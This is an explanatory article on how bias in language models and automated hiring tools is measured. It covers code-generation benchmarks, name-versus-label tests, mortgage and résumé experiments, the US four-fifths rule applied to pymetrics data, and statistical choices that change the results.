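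A model can also get a high FairScore if it rarely uses an attribute but is very biased when it does. CodeGemma left age out of 93% of its hiring functions, which gave it a FairScore of 0.93. In the functions that did use age, its $E$ was only 0.01, so almost all the points went to one age group.

In hiring, most models favoured younger candidates and many favoured women. The GPT models sometimes gave women extra points, with the stated aim of increasing diversity in jobs held mostly by men. In college admissions, every model favoured applicants whose parents had advanced degrees, which a benchmark limited to race and sex would have missed.

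Du and colleagues also had models write test cases for functions that used only neutral attributes. For example, a model might have to invent a person at high risk of HIV, including their sex and race, and models often made this person a Black man. Most models had lower FairScores on this task than on writing scoring functions. Test cases are not used to decide how anyone is treated, so these results show stereotypes rather than biased decision rules.

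### Reasoning and the order of attributes

Sun and colleagues had nine models write programs for FairCoder's scoring tasks, with and without reasoning first. Reasoning lowered the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%, but the effect varied greatly between models. The table shows six of the models, with a code quality score from 0 to 1 based on an automatic check for errors and poor style.

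| Model | Biased without reasoning | Biased with reasoning | Quality without reasoning | Quality with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78% | 21% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 56% | 7% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 56% | 36% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71% | 59% | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60% | 64% | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The first four models in the table had by far the largest drops in quality. Their bias rates fell by 47 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 points for the other five models in the study. The checker counts a program as unbiased if it finds no rule that gives groups different points, so an incomplete program could pass. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from worse code. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that reasoning shifted the models' focus from code quality to fairness.

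Rabbi and colleagues found the opposite effect, with step-by-step prompts increasing bias. They used different tasks and counted only programs that ran, which could account for part of the disagreement. For example, suppose 60 of 100 programs are biased, and step-by-step prompting then leaves only 50 with a working rule. If 30 of those 50 are biased, the bias rate is 30% of all programs but still 60% of those that work.

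Rabbi and colleagues also use Pass@attribute, which measures whether a program uses the neutral attributes it needs and avoids sensitive ones. An empty program would score badly even though it treats everyone alike.

A model can reason fairly and still write an unfair program. In one case that Sun and colleagues describe, the model's reasoning included a reminder not to disadvantage any group, but the function it wrote gave an extra point to men and to minority applicants.

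The order of the attributes can also affect the measured bias. When Sun and colleagues moved the sensitive attributes from the start of the list to the end, the share of biased programs fell from 50.4% to 43.7% for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 66.3% to 68.4% for Qwen3 8B. The gap between the models grew from 16 to 25 percentage points. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling their lists, as did Bui and colleagues.

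## Tests in which a model judges an applicant directly

An employer can also have a language model read each application instead of using the program. The gap a test measures then depends on how the profile conveys group membership, how strong the applicant is, and how much information about the job the prompt includes.

### Building a profile

Researchers who use real texts must remove signs of the original person's identity. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), a test of how names affect employment recommendations, used ten men's and ten women's biographies for each of 28 occupations. GPT-4o replaced each name with a placeholder and each "he" or "she" with "they". The researchers also removed web links and checked all 560 texts by hand, then inserted each of 320 names in turn. Some traces of the original person's sex may have remained, but every name appeared in the same biographies, so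 those traces could not favour one name over another.

VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment that randomly assigned identities to about 361,000 fictitious résumés. Random assignment makes the groups' qualifications equal on average, so the researchers do not need matched pairs.

The profile then needs a signal of group membership.

| Signal | Example | What else it may convey |
|---|---|---|
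| Stated label | "Gender: Female" at the top of a CV | That the attribute matters to whoever wrote the prompt |
| Name | Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington | Social class |
| Wording or affiliation | Membership of a college's alumni network | Prestige, location or a real difference in qualifications |

Hobbies and languages, which the Singapore and Australian tests used, belong in the last row.

### What a name conveys

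The use of names comes from field experiments with human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They used birth records to find first names much more common among White Americans than Black Americans, or the reverse, and assigned them to the résumés at random. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, about one for every ten sent, compared with about one for every fifteen with Black-sounding names.

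Part of that gap may reflect assumptions about class rather than race. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis asked people to guess a person's race from their name. They were less likely to identify as Black the names that highly educated Black mothers more often choose, such as Jalen and Nia, than those that less educated Black mothers more often choose, such as DaShawn and Tanisha. A researcher who picks the names that people most reliably recognise as Black may therefore also pick names that suggest a poorer background.

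Language models make similar associations. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked how models interpret the names in *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark for decisions about applicants and patients. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but their impressions of social class varied with race. The researchers therefore describe any gap they find as a response to everything a name conveys.

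Suppose a model deducts five points from applicants whose names it associates with a working-class background, whatever their race. If it does this for 60% of the Black-sounding names and 20% of the White-sounding ones, the test will show an average racial gap of two points. Real applicants with those names would lose the same points, so the gap is a genuine difference in treatment. To find out whether race itself affects the score, the researcher would need names from several class backgrounds within each racial group.

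### Early tests with labels and names

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) compared stated labels with names. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to write 70 decision scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan or offer someone a job, in which "yes" was always the favourable answer. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, for 135 versions of each scenario.

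One set of prompts stated race, gender and age, while the other stated age and used a name to suggest race and gender. Without any instruction about fairness, Claude 2 favoured women and non-White people in some scenarios and disadvantaged people over 60. The effects were smaller in the prompts that used names. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, note that simple instructions worked well in these scenarios, including one telling the model that it was really important for demographic characteristics not to influence the decision.

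For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues selected 1,000 real loan applications from the US mortgage disclosure files, which omit credit scores. They made a version of each application for every combination of two races and three credit scores. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical White applicants, and charging them higher interest rates. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. An instruction to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates.

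The researchers chose the race shown in each prompt, so it had no connection with the borrower's income or debts. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of the race label. It does not show how the model would treat the real Black and White applicants in the files, whose finances may differ partly because of past discrimination.

### Adding details of a real job

Karvonen and Marks tested whether anti-bias instructions still work when a prompt looks more like one an employer might use. In one test, they took 120 real information technology résumés, removed nine very long ones, and changed the names to signal race and gender. The model acted as a screening agent and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get an interview.

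The simple prompts contained little beyond the task and the résumé. The realistic ones added some of the following:

- the name and location of a company such as Meta or General Motors
- a description of its culture from its public careers page
- an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%

Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder of discrimination law, and the longest set out detailed principles for fair hiring. The published gaps are averages across all four instructions, so they do not show how well the best one worked.

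The models showed little bias with simple prompts, but with realistic ones, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. They appeared in commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and in open ones such as Gemma 3. Even without the instruction about the top 10%, describing Meta's location and culture produced a gap of up to 11% in favour of Black candidates.

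An auditor who used only the simple prompts would have concluded that the instructions had eliminated the bias. The models' explanations would not have revealed it either. When Karvonen and Marks asked for brief reasoning before the answer, the models gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that still differed by race or gender.

Removing names did not eliminate the gaps, because other details on a résumé can suggest race. The researchers signalled race on anonymous résumés by adding a line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard University or Morehouse College) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Each historically Black college was paired with a mostly White one in the same region and of broadly similar academic standing, but the models could still have been responding to prestige.

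To check, Karvonen and Marks altered the model's internal activity:

1. They gave the model profiles from Tamkin and colleagues' dataset that differed by race, and recorded the average internal activity for each group.
2. They used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race.
3. While the model judged the résumés, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

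This change significantly reduced the gap between colleges. If prestige alone had caused the gap, the change should have had little effect, so this is good evidence that the models inferred race from the colleges. They may also have inferred class, because a direction learned partly from names could capture class as well as race. Across all the tests, the method kept gaps below 2.5%, and usually below 1%.

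### Which groups the models favour

Several other tests also found advantages for women and for Black or non-White candidates. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues altered application materials and found that models slightly favoured women and non-White applicants. They suspect this comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to correct biases.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. An earlier version, with 27 models, reported advantages for female and Black candidates but disadvantages for disabled candidates. A test limited to race and gender would have missed the disadvantages for disabled candidates.

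Other results differ on race. The experiment that VoxDev describes found that models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a study of résumé search systems, also found the worst outcomes for Black men. The older mortgage experiment found a disadvantage for Black applicants in general. These studies used different models, tasks and signals, so the change in direction cannot be attributed to newer training alone.

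The format of the question can also affect the measured bias. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. A preference for whichever CV comes first can look like a preference for one sex unless each name appears equally often in each position.

### When a model also writes the résumé

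Most tests start with a finished résumé, but many applicants now use a language model to write theirs, which may improve their scores. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported that two recruitment platforms scored generic AI-written résumés higher than human-written ones, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information.

*Automating inequality?*, published in the journal PNAS in November 2026, tested both the writing and the judging. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, registered the plan for the experiments at Bocconi University in Milan. The plan had three conditions: the prompt described the applicant as a woman, described the applicant as a man, or did not mention gender. The last condition helps show whether a gap comes from penalising one sex or favouring the other.

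In the main experiment, six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2, each wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations, or 35,280 in total. According to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, résumés written for women put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion.

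The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier to identify the intended gender from the remaining words. The classifier was right 81% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that this figure applies to the generated texts. The figure does not show how often an employer could identify a real applicant's gender.

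The researchers separately tested how models judged the résumés, because the classifier's success does not show that the wording affected anyone's chances. Changing only the stated gender on a résumé changed its score, and so did the difference in wording.

An invented example shows how the two effects can add up.

| | Judged as a man's résumé | Judged as a woman's résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a man | 80 | 79 |
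| Written for a woman | 79 | 78 |

A man whose résumé was written for a man gets 80 points, and a woman whose résumé was written for a woman gets 78. A standard counterfactual test, which changes only the label on a finished résumé, would detect just one point of this two-point gap. Removing the label would leave the other point, because the wording would still differ.

In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, female candidates scored about 2.7% lower than men. Where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, they scored higher than men by about the same amount, so the average gap across all occupations was close to zero. When gender was stated, the models also recommended salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women. This is about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, and the difference could reach about $186 in occupations with especially large pay gaps.

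More detail about education and experience made the résumés written for men and women more alike, but did not remove the bias in how models judged them. Telling the models to be gender-neutral had almost no effect. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), which collected experts' reactions, reports that scores for women rose by more than 20% when the researchers told the models to favour women. That increase is several times the original gap, so the instruction would create a much larger bias in favour of women.

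These results add to Karvonen and Marks's evidence that instructions can fail, but the two studies differ on the direction of the bias. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured women for jobs in information technology, where most workers are men. They tested older models, asked for a yes-or-no decision, and did not cover the range of occupations in the PNAS study.

### Whether labels and names give the same result

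In the PNAS study, five of the six models still recommended lower salaries for women in occupations with large pay gaps when a name replaced the stated gender, but GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern. A tester who used only names or only stated gender could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how a model responds to the other.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) asked models what salary a candidate should aim for. Stating that the candidate was male raised the recommended figure by an average of $2,408. A second experiment, with 80,000 prompts that conveyed gender only through names, found that all four models also recommended more for men. The gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, so the result for one model would not have reliably predicted the size of the gap in another.

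The November 2026 test by Ul Haq and colleagues compared the two signals on 572 real CVs from 11 occupations. The researchers either stated the attribute at the top of the CV or changed the candidate's name. Each model rated a CV on seven criteria, such as required skills, seniority and education, and a fixed formula combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each group with a reference group that had the same kind of signal, so the effect of simply adding a line cancelled out.

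The table gives some of the results for the two decision models, JEV and Laya.

| Comparison | Model | Difference with a label | Difference with a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | JEV | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Black and White | JEV | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Asian and White | JEV | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| African and North American origin | JEV | +0.37 | +0.11 |
| African and North American origin | Laya | −0.09 | +0.09 |
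| Middle Eastern and North American origin | Laya | −0.24 | +0.07 |

A positive number means that the first group scored higher. All the differences are statistically significant except the one for the Asian label.

For Laya, a candidate described as African scored slightly lower than one described as North American, but a candidate with an African name scored slightly higher than one with a North American name. The label and the name clearly convey different information to the model, though the test cannot show what the difference is.

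All these gaps are tiny on a 100-point scale. JEV's largest was 0.37, and in its rankings of 41 to 65 CVs, no change moved candidates by more than 0.4 places on average. In Laya's rankings, Black-sounding names moved candidates down by 2 places on average, but White-sounding names also moved them down by about 1.5, so most of that shift came from changing the name at all. The two GPT-6 models showed no statistically significant differences in score, but their scores varied more from run to run. That makes a gap of JEV's size harder to detect, so the result does not show that they were fairer.

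### Measuring small effects with repeated decisions

AgentFairBench deals with this variation by asking for the same decisions many times. Its invented profiles contain only facts relevant to the decision, such as work history or financial figures, and vary in difficulty. Each profile has six versions, with names that suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

In hiring, the model decides whether the candidate should advance and gives a score from 0 to 100. In lending, it approves or rejects the application and chooses one of five interest-rate levels. The interest-rate level can show unequal treatment of two borrowers who both get a loan. The benchmark also covers medical triage.

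Morla and colleagues also varied the instructions. The model had to do one of the following:

- decide immediately
- reason step by step
- imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic
- say whether it wanted one more piece of information before deciding
- follow a longer instruction that did not ask for reasoning

The last condition is a control. If a longer instruction has the same effect as step-by-step reasoning, the reasoning is probably not the cause. Although the benchmark's name refers to agents, each decision is a single reply, and the model never receives the extra information it requests. The results are therefore weak evidence about systems that search for information or work through several stages.

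The study covers 7,909 decisions by four models. In four hiring comparisons, scores differed systematically by name, and White men's names had the lowest scores each time. The effect was only 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of a model's repeated scores for the same profile. If those repeated scores had a standard deviation of four points, the effect would be about 0.6 to 1.2 points.

An effect this small is easy to miss with a single answer per profile, and random variation is easy to mistake for an effect. An earlier draft compared the spread between six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and treated a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. But six random numbers tend to be more spread out than two, so a ratio of about 2.25 would be expected even if names had no effect.

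### Why borderline applicants reveal more

A small bias rarely changes the decision about a clearly qualified or clearly unqualified applicant. It matters most for applicants close to the cut-off.

The size of this effect can be calculated with log-odds, the scale on which Tamkin and colleagues measured discrimination. If a model says yes with probability $p$, the log-odds are

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

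Suppose that belonging to a favoured group adds 0.4 to the log-odds for every applicant.

| Chance of a yes without the advantage | Chance with the advantage | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 59.9% | 9.9 points |
| 80% | 85.6% | 5.6 points |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 points |
| 99% | 99.3% | 0.3 points |

The bias is the same in every row, but the gap is more than 30 times as large for the applicant with an even chance as for the one who is almost certain to succeed. A test that uses only excellent candidates could therefore find almost no difference in a biased model. In the mortgage experiment, racial gaps were also largest for riskier loans and applicants with low credit scores. At a score of 640, the model approved about 95% of White applicants but fewer than 80% of Black applicants.

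The table assumes that group membership always has the same weight. A model might instead rely on it more when an applicant's qualifications are unclear, which would make the gap for borderline applicants even larger.

Which applicants are borderline depends on how selective the employer is. A good but not outstanding candidate may easily pass an ordinary screening but be a close case when only the top 10% get an interview. This may be one reason selective prompts revealed more bias in Karvonen and Marks's study. It is less clear why adding a company description had the same effect, unless the description also made the models more demanding.

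Small changes in score or rank can also alter who is shortlisted. In the PNAS study, a score gap of 2.7% in the most male-dominated occupations lowered women's chance of passing the first screening by 4.8 percentage points. In the test by Ul Haq and colleagues, adding a man's name removed 8.2% of JEV's shortlisted candidates from the top five, while simply rerunning the model removed 2.9%. The difference amounts to about three people across the 11 occupations, even though the average change in rank was less than half a place.

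Recording scores or probabilities as well as decisions reduces the problem. Researchers can also include more borderline profiles, but the measured gap will then overstate the effect on a typical group of applicants. With the bias in the table, a test of only applicants with a 50% chance would find a gap of 9.9 points. If 20% of an employer's real applicants had a 50% chance and the other 80% had a 95% chance, the overall gap would be about 3.3 points.

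## How averaging and statistical tests change the result

In this invented example, a company's screening program handles two jobs, and 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Financial analyst | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |

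The program recommends 60% of each group across both jobs, so the demographic parity difference is zero, but the gap within each job is 20 percentage points. The high rate for Black applicants at the warehouse doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to be an analyst. In the PNAS study, opposite gaps in male- and female-dominated occupations almost cancelled out in the same way. Pooling can also create a gap, as it did in the Berkeley admissions figures.

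### The US selection-rate test

The four-fifths rule is half of the test that US regulators use to decide whether a selection procedure deserves scrutiny. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, set out both halves. Let $s_g$ be the selection rate of the group in question, $s_h$ the rate of the group with the highest rate, and $n_g$ and $n_h$ the numbers of applicants. The procedure has an adverse impact on the group if

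$$\frac{s_g}{s_h} < 0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad z = \frac{s_h - s_g}{\sqrt{\dfrac{v}{n_g}+\dfrac{v}{n_h}}} \geq 1.96$$

where $v = p(1-p)$ and $p$ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The first condition asks whether the gap is large, and the second asks whether chance could easily explain it.

For the analyst job, the ratio is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The combined rate is 60%, so $v$ is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The denominator of $z$ is √(0.24/100 + 0.24/100), or about 0.069, so $z$ is 0.2/0.069, or 2.9. The program therefore has an adverse impact on Black analysts and, by the same arithmetic, on White warehouse workers. Pooling both jobs gives a ratio of 1 and a $z$ of 0.

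The two conditions can pull apart, as these four invented cases show.

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | z | Adverse impact on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.71 | 1.3 | No |
| 900 of 1,000 | 750 of 1,000 | 0.83 | 8.8 | No |
| 100 of 1,000 | 70 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 2.4 | Yes |

The second employer has the same rates as the first but too few applicants for the test to detect a problem. The third has a gap of 15 points and rejects members of group B two and a half times as often, yet it passes. The fourth fails with a gap of only 3 points. A researcher who used the demographic parity difference would rate the third employer as worse than the fourth.

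### Four million real applications

Bommasani and colleagues applied the test to 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all of them by having applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The classifiers used data on how people played, not names or résumés.

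The pooled applications show little sign of a problem. The classifiers recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold, and researchers at pymetrics had published a similar result. Testing each position separately gives a different result.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
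|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 | 47 of 883 |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the highest rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 25.87% is the share of applications from Black applicants that went to these positions, not the share the classifiers wrongly rejected. Dividing the last row by the row above it gives the average gap at these positions, which was about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants.

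Adding the 11,513 missing recommendations would raise the overall rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, above the White rate. Black applicants must therefore have done comparatively well at other positions, or applied more often to positions that recommended most people, and this partly hid the gaps in the pooled rate.

Grouping positions by occupation hid the gaps almost as well. In business and financial jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, which passes, even though 14% of the positions showed adverse impact. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that the earlier research had covered far fewer positions, some of them overseas.

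Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the new findings. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, records the company's earlier claim that it tests each model against the four-fifths rule before using it. An outside study that pymetrics funded inspected seven models and supported the claim. That result and the new findings could both be true, because a model that passes on test data can still fail if later applicants are different.

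The level of analysis has legal consequences. US guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job, since an employer fills one job at a time. Official guidance on New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, appears to let an auditor combine a vendor's data from many employers. On that reading, the program in the opening example would get a perfect score.

Adverse impact is grounds for an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer can still argue that the test measures something the job requires, and Bommasani and colleagues had no data on whether the games predict good work. Many of the applicants also lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule is only a benchmark. Even in the United States, the rule's future is unclear because a 2025 executive order targets liability for unintentional discrimination. Burrows,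 who formerly chaired the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, defends that liability in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) as one of the few existing ways to hold automated hiring systems to account.

### What counts as no bias

A significance test compares a result with a baseline, the value a researcher would expect if there were no bias. Bui and colleagues set the baseline at 0.0001%, which is almost zero. For each combination of model, dataset and sensitive attribute, they tested whether the share of programs that used the attribute was above this baseline. For machine-learning pipelines, the share was significantly higher in 196 of 200 combinations.

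With a baseline so close to zero, the result depends heavily on a technical choice. Each combination has 50 programs, so a single program that uses race gives a rate of 2%. The $z$ statistic divides this rate, minus the baseline, by a standard error, and there are two common ways to calculate one. The first uses the variance expected under the baseline $p_0$:

$$z = \frac{0.02 - 0.000001}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/50}} \approx 141$$

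The second uses the variance implied by the observed rate:

$$z = \frac{0.02 - 0.000001}{\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98/50}} \approx 1$$

Depending on the formula, the same single program is therefore either overwhelming evidence or no evidence. Bui and colleagues do not state which formula they used. They call the test a z-test in their methods and a t-test in their results. A t-test would use the observed variance, but the inconsistent naming is not enough to show which formula they used.

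The rate at which a model uses irrelevant attributes is a more informative baseline. Llama 3.3 70B used them 11% of the time, so a researcher could test whether it used race more often than that. The table compares the three approaches. After a correction for 200 comparisons, a one-sided test at the paper's significance level of 0.001 requires a $z$ of about 4.4.

| Programs that use race, out of 50 | z against almost zero, baseline variance | z against almost zero, observed variance | z against 11%, baseline variance |
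|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 707 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| 15 | 2,121 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 45 | 6,364 | 21.2 | 17.9 |

The main finding holds under any of these choices, because pipelines used sensitive attributes about 88% of the time, or in roughly 44 of 50 programs. The choice matters more for the claim that tests based on if-statements miss bias. Of the 46 combinations without a significant result, 42 were for if-statements, including the use of race by Qwen2.5 Coder 32B in the income task. That model never used race there if the researchers used the baseline variance, but if they used the observed variance, it could have done so in up to 14 of the 50 programs, which most people would consider biased.

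The right baseline depends on the claim. A single use of race is enough to show that a model sometimes violates fairness through unawareness, and this needs no significance test. To show that a model uses race more than useless information such as favourite colour, a researcher has to measure its use of both, ideally in the same prompts.

The hiring data has a similar problem with repeated rejections. Among people who applied to four positions screened by pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. To judge whether this was unusual, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often a group of different people, each applying to one of the same positions, would all have been rejected. For every number of applications, single applicants were rejected from all their positions more often than that.

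Bommasani and colleagues then made the same comparison with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess of repeated rejections at pymetrics may come from employers sharing a single vendor.

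But the fictitious applicants were designed to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Weak candidates will often be rejected repeatedly, even by employers who have nothing in common, so the rate expected from independent decisions is too low a baseline for real people. Sending the same real applicants through several vendors would give a fairer comparison. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection. The selection-rate test is unaffected because it requires no assumption about quality.

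### One program or five

A bias score also depends on how researchers combine several answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues report three scores for age bias in GPT-4-turbo: 52.1% for single programs, 84.1% for prompts with at least one biased program in five, and 18.3% for prompts where all five programs were biased.

All three figures describe the same model, and any of them could be used in a headline, but together they are more informative than any one alone. Of the 334 prompts, 61 always led to age bias, 53 never did, and 220 gave mixed results.

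If every prompt had had the same 52.1% risk, about 97% of prompts would have produced at least one biased program and 4% would have produced five. If the model had been perfectly consistent, all three scores would have been 52.1%. The real figures lie in between, so both the wording of the task and chance affect whether a program is biased.

The choice of score can also reverse a ranking, as it does for GPT-3.5-turbo.

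| Attribute | Single program | At least one in five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24.0% | 63.2% | 2.7% |
| Education | 24.9% | 49.1% | 6.0% |

Age and education bias are almost equally common when each program is counted separately. When the five programs generated from each prompt are grouped, age bias looks worse if one biased program is enough to count the prompt as biased, but education bias looks worse if all five must be biased. This is because age bias appeared occasionally across many prompts, while education bias recurred on fewer of them.

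The single-program risk applies to a developer who requests one program and uses it. The at-least-one score suits a company where many developers make the same request, because it measures how often at least one of them would get a biased program. More runs can raise this score but never lower it, so a score from five runs is not comparable with one from ten. The all-five score measures how often trying again would not have helped. GPT-4-turbo wrote at least one program without age bias for 82% of prompts, so a developer who tested five programs could usually have found one, although it might have been biased in some other way or failed to do the task.

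Bui and colleagues avoided this variation by always taking the model's most likely next word, which in principle gives the same program every time for the same prompt. Their 50 results per task therefore vary only because the prompts differ. When they allowed more randomness, the rate for pipelines by Gemma 3 27B ranged from 68% to 83%, compared with 71% in the main experiment. A difference of a few points between two models could easily disappear at another randomness setting.

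### Small groups

Testing each position separately avoids the cancellation in the opening example, but it leaves fewer people in each test. If a position has 15 Black applicants and the program recommends nine of them, the rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

A significance test on a small group of applicants will usually miss a real gap. Suppose a program's true recommendation rates are 60% for one group and 45% for another, a ratio of 0.75. The gap reaches statistical significance only about one time in five with 30 applicants in each group, and slightly more than half the time with 100 in each. A finding of "no significant adverse impact" at a small employer may therefore mean only that too few people applied for the test to detect a gap.

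Small groups also produce low ratios by accident, because the test compares each group with whichever group did best. If every applicant in four groups of 30 has a 50% chance of a recommendation, the best group's rate will average about 59% by luck, and a typical group's ratio will be about 0.84. Requiring statistical significance guards against this, but an average of many such ratios has no such protection. Bommasani and colleagues report an aggregate ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, which appears to be an average over positions. Dividing the pooled rates gives 0.90, and luck could account for part of the difference.

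Missing data shrink the groups further. About 62% of the applicants did not identify themselves as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, mostly because they gave no race. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 people had reported their race, and they expect their totals to understate the adverse impact. The totals probably do understate the number of people affected, but the gaps could be larger or smaller than measured if people who reported their race played the games differently from those who did not.

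### Many comparisons

A test with a 5% false positive rate will flag about 50 of 1,000 positions even if none has a real gap. Researchers who test many positions, attributes or models correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each gap, and the choice of correction can change which gaps count as statistically significant.

The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which Bui and colleagues used. It divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm low. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions it flags:

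1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real gap.
2. Compare the p-value in place $i$ with $0.05 \times i/m$.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and flag that position and all those before it.

For example, if five positions have p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.027, 0.045 and 0.30, the first four are significant at 5% without a correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three remain significant. Bonferroni applies a limit of 0.01 to every position, so only the first remains significant.

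In the pymetrics data, the correction changed the results for some groups much more than for others.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

After correction, the findings for Black and Asian applicants shrink but remain substantial, while the finding for Hispanic applicants almost disappears. A report with only the uncorrected figures would have listed three disadvantaged groups instead of two.

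The corrected figures are better for describing the vendor as a whole. But for a regulator investigating one employer, the evidence about that employer's job doesn't become weaker when somebody else tests 771 other jobs. Bommasani and colleagues similarly note that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement.

### Variation between trained models

Chance also enters when a researcher trains a classifier, because a slightly different sample of the same records would have produced a slightly different model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied how often such models disagree about the same person. They trained many models on random resamples of each dataset and calculated a score called self-consistency, the probability that two of the models give a person the same prediction. If $B_1$ of $B$ models approve an applicant and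 $B_0$ reject the same applicant, it is

$$\text{SC} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

If all 100 models approve an applicant, the applicant's score is 1. If 50 approve and 50 reject, the score is about 0.49, and the decision depends on which records happened to be in the training sample.

Cooper and colleagues found that for some people in the standard datasets, predictions were close to arbitrary because they varied from one trained model to the next. They combined the models' votes and withheld a prediction where the models disagreed too much. On most of the benchmarks they tested, the remaining predictions were close to fair before they applied any method for reducing bias. Part of the unfairness that earlier papers measured, and then claimed to reduce, may therefore have been variation between trained models.

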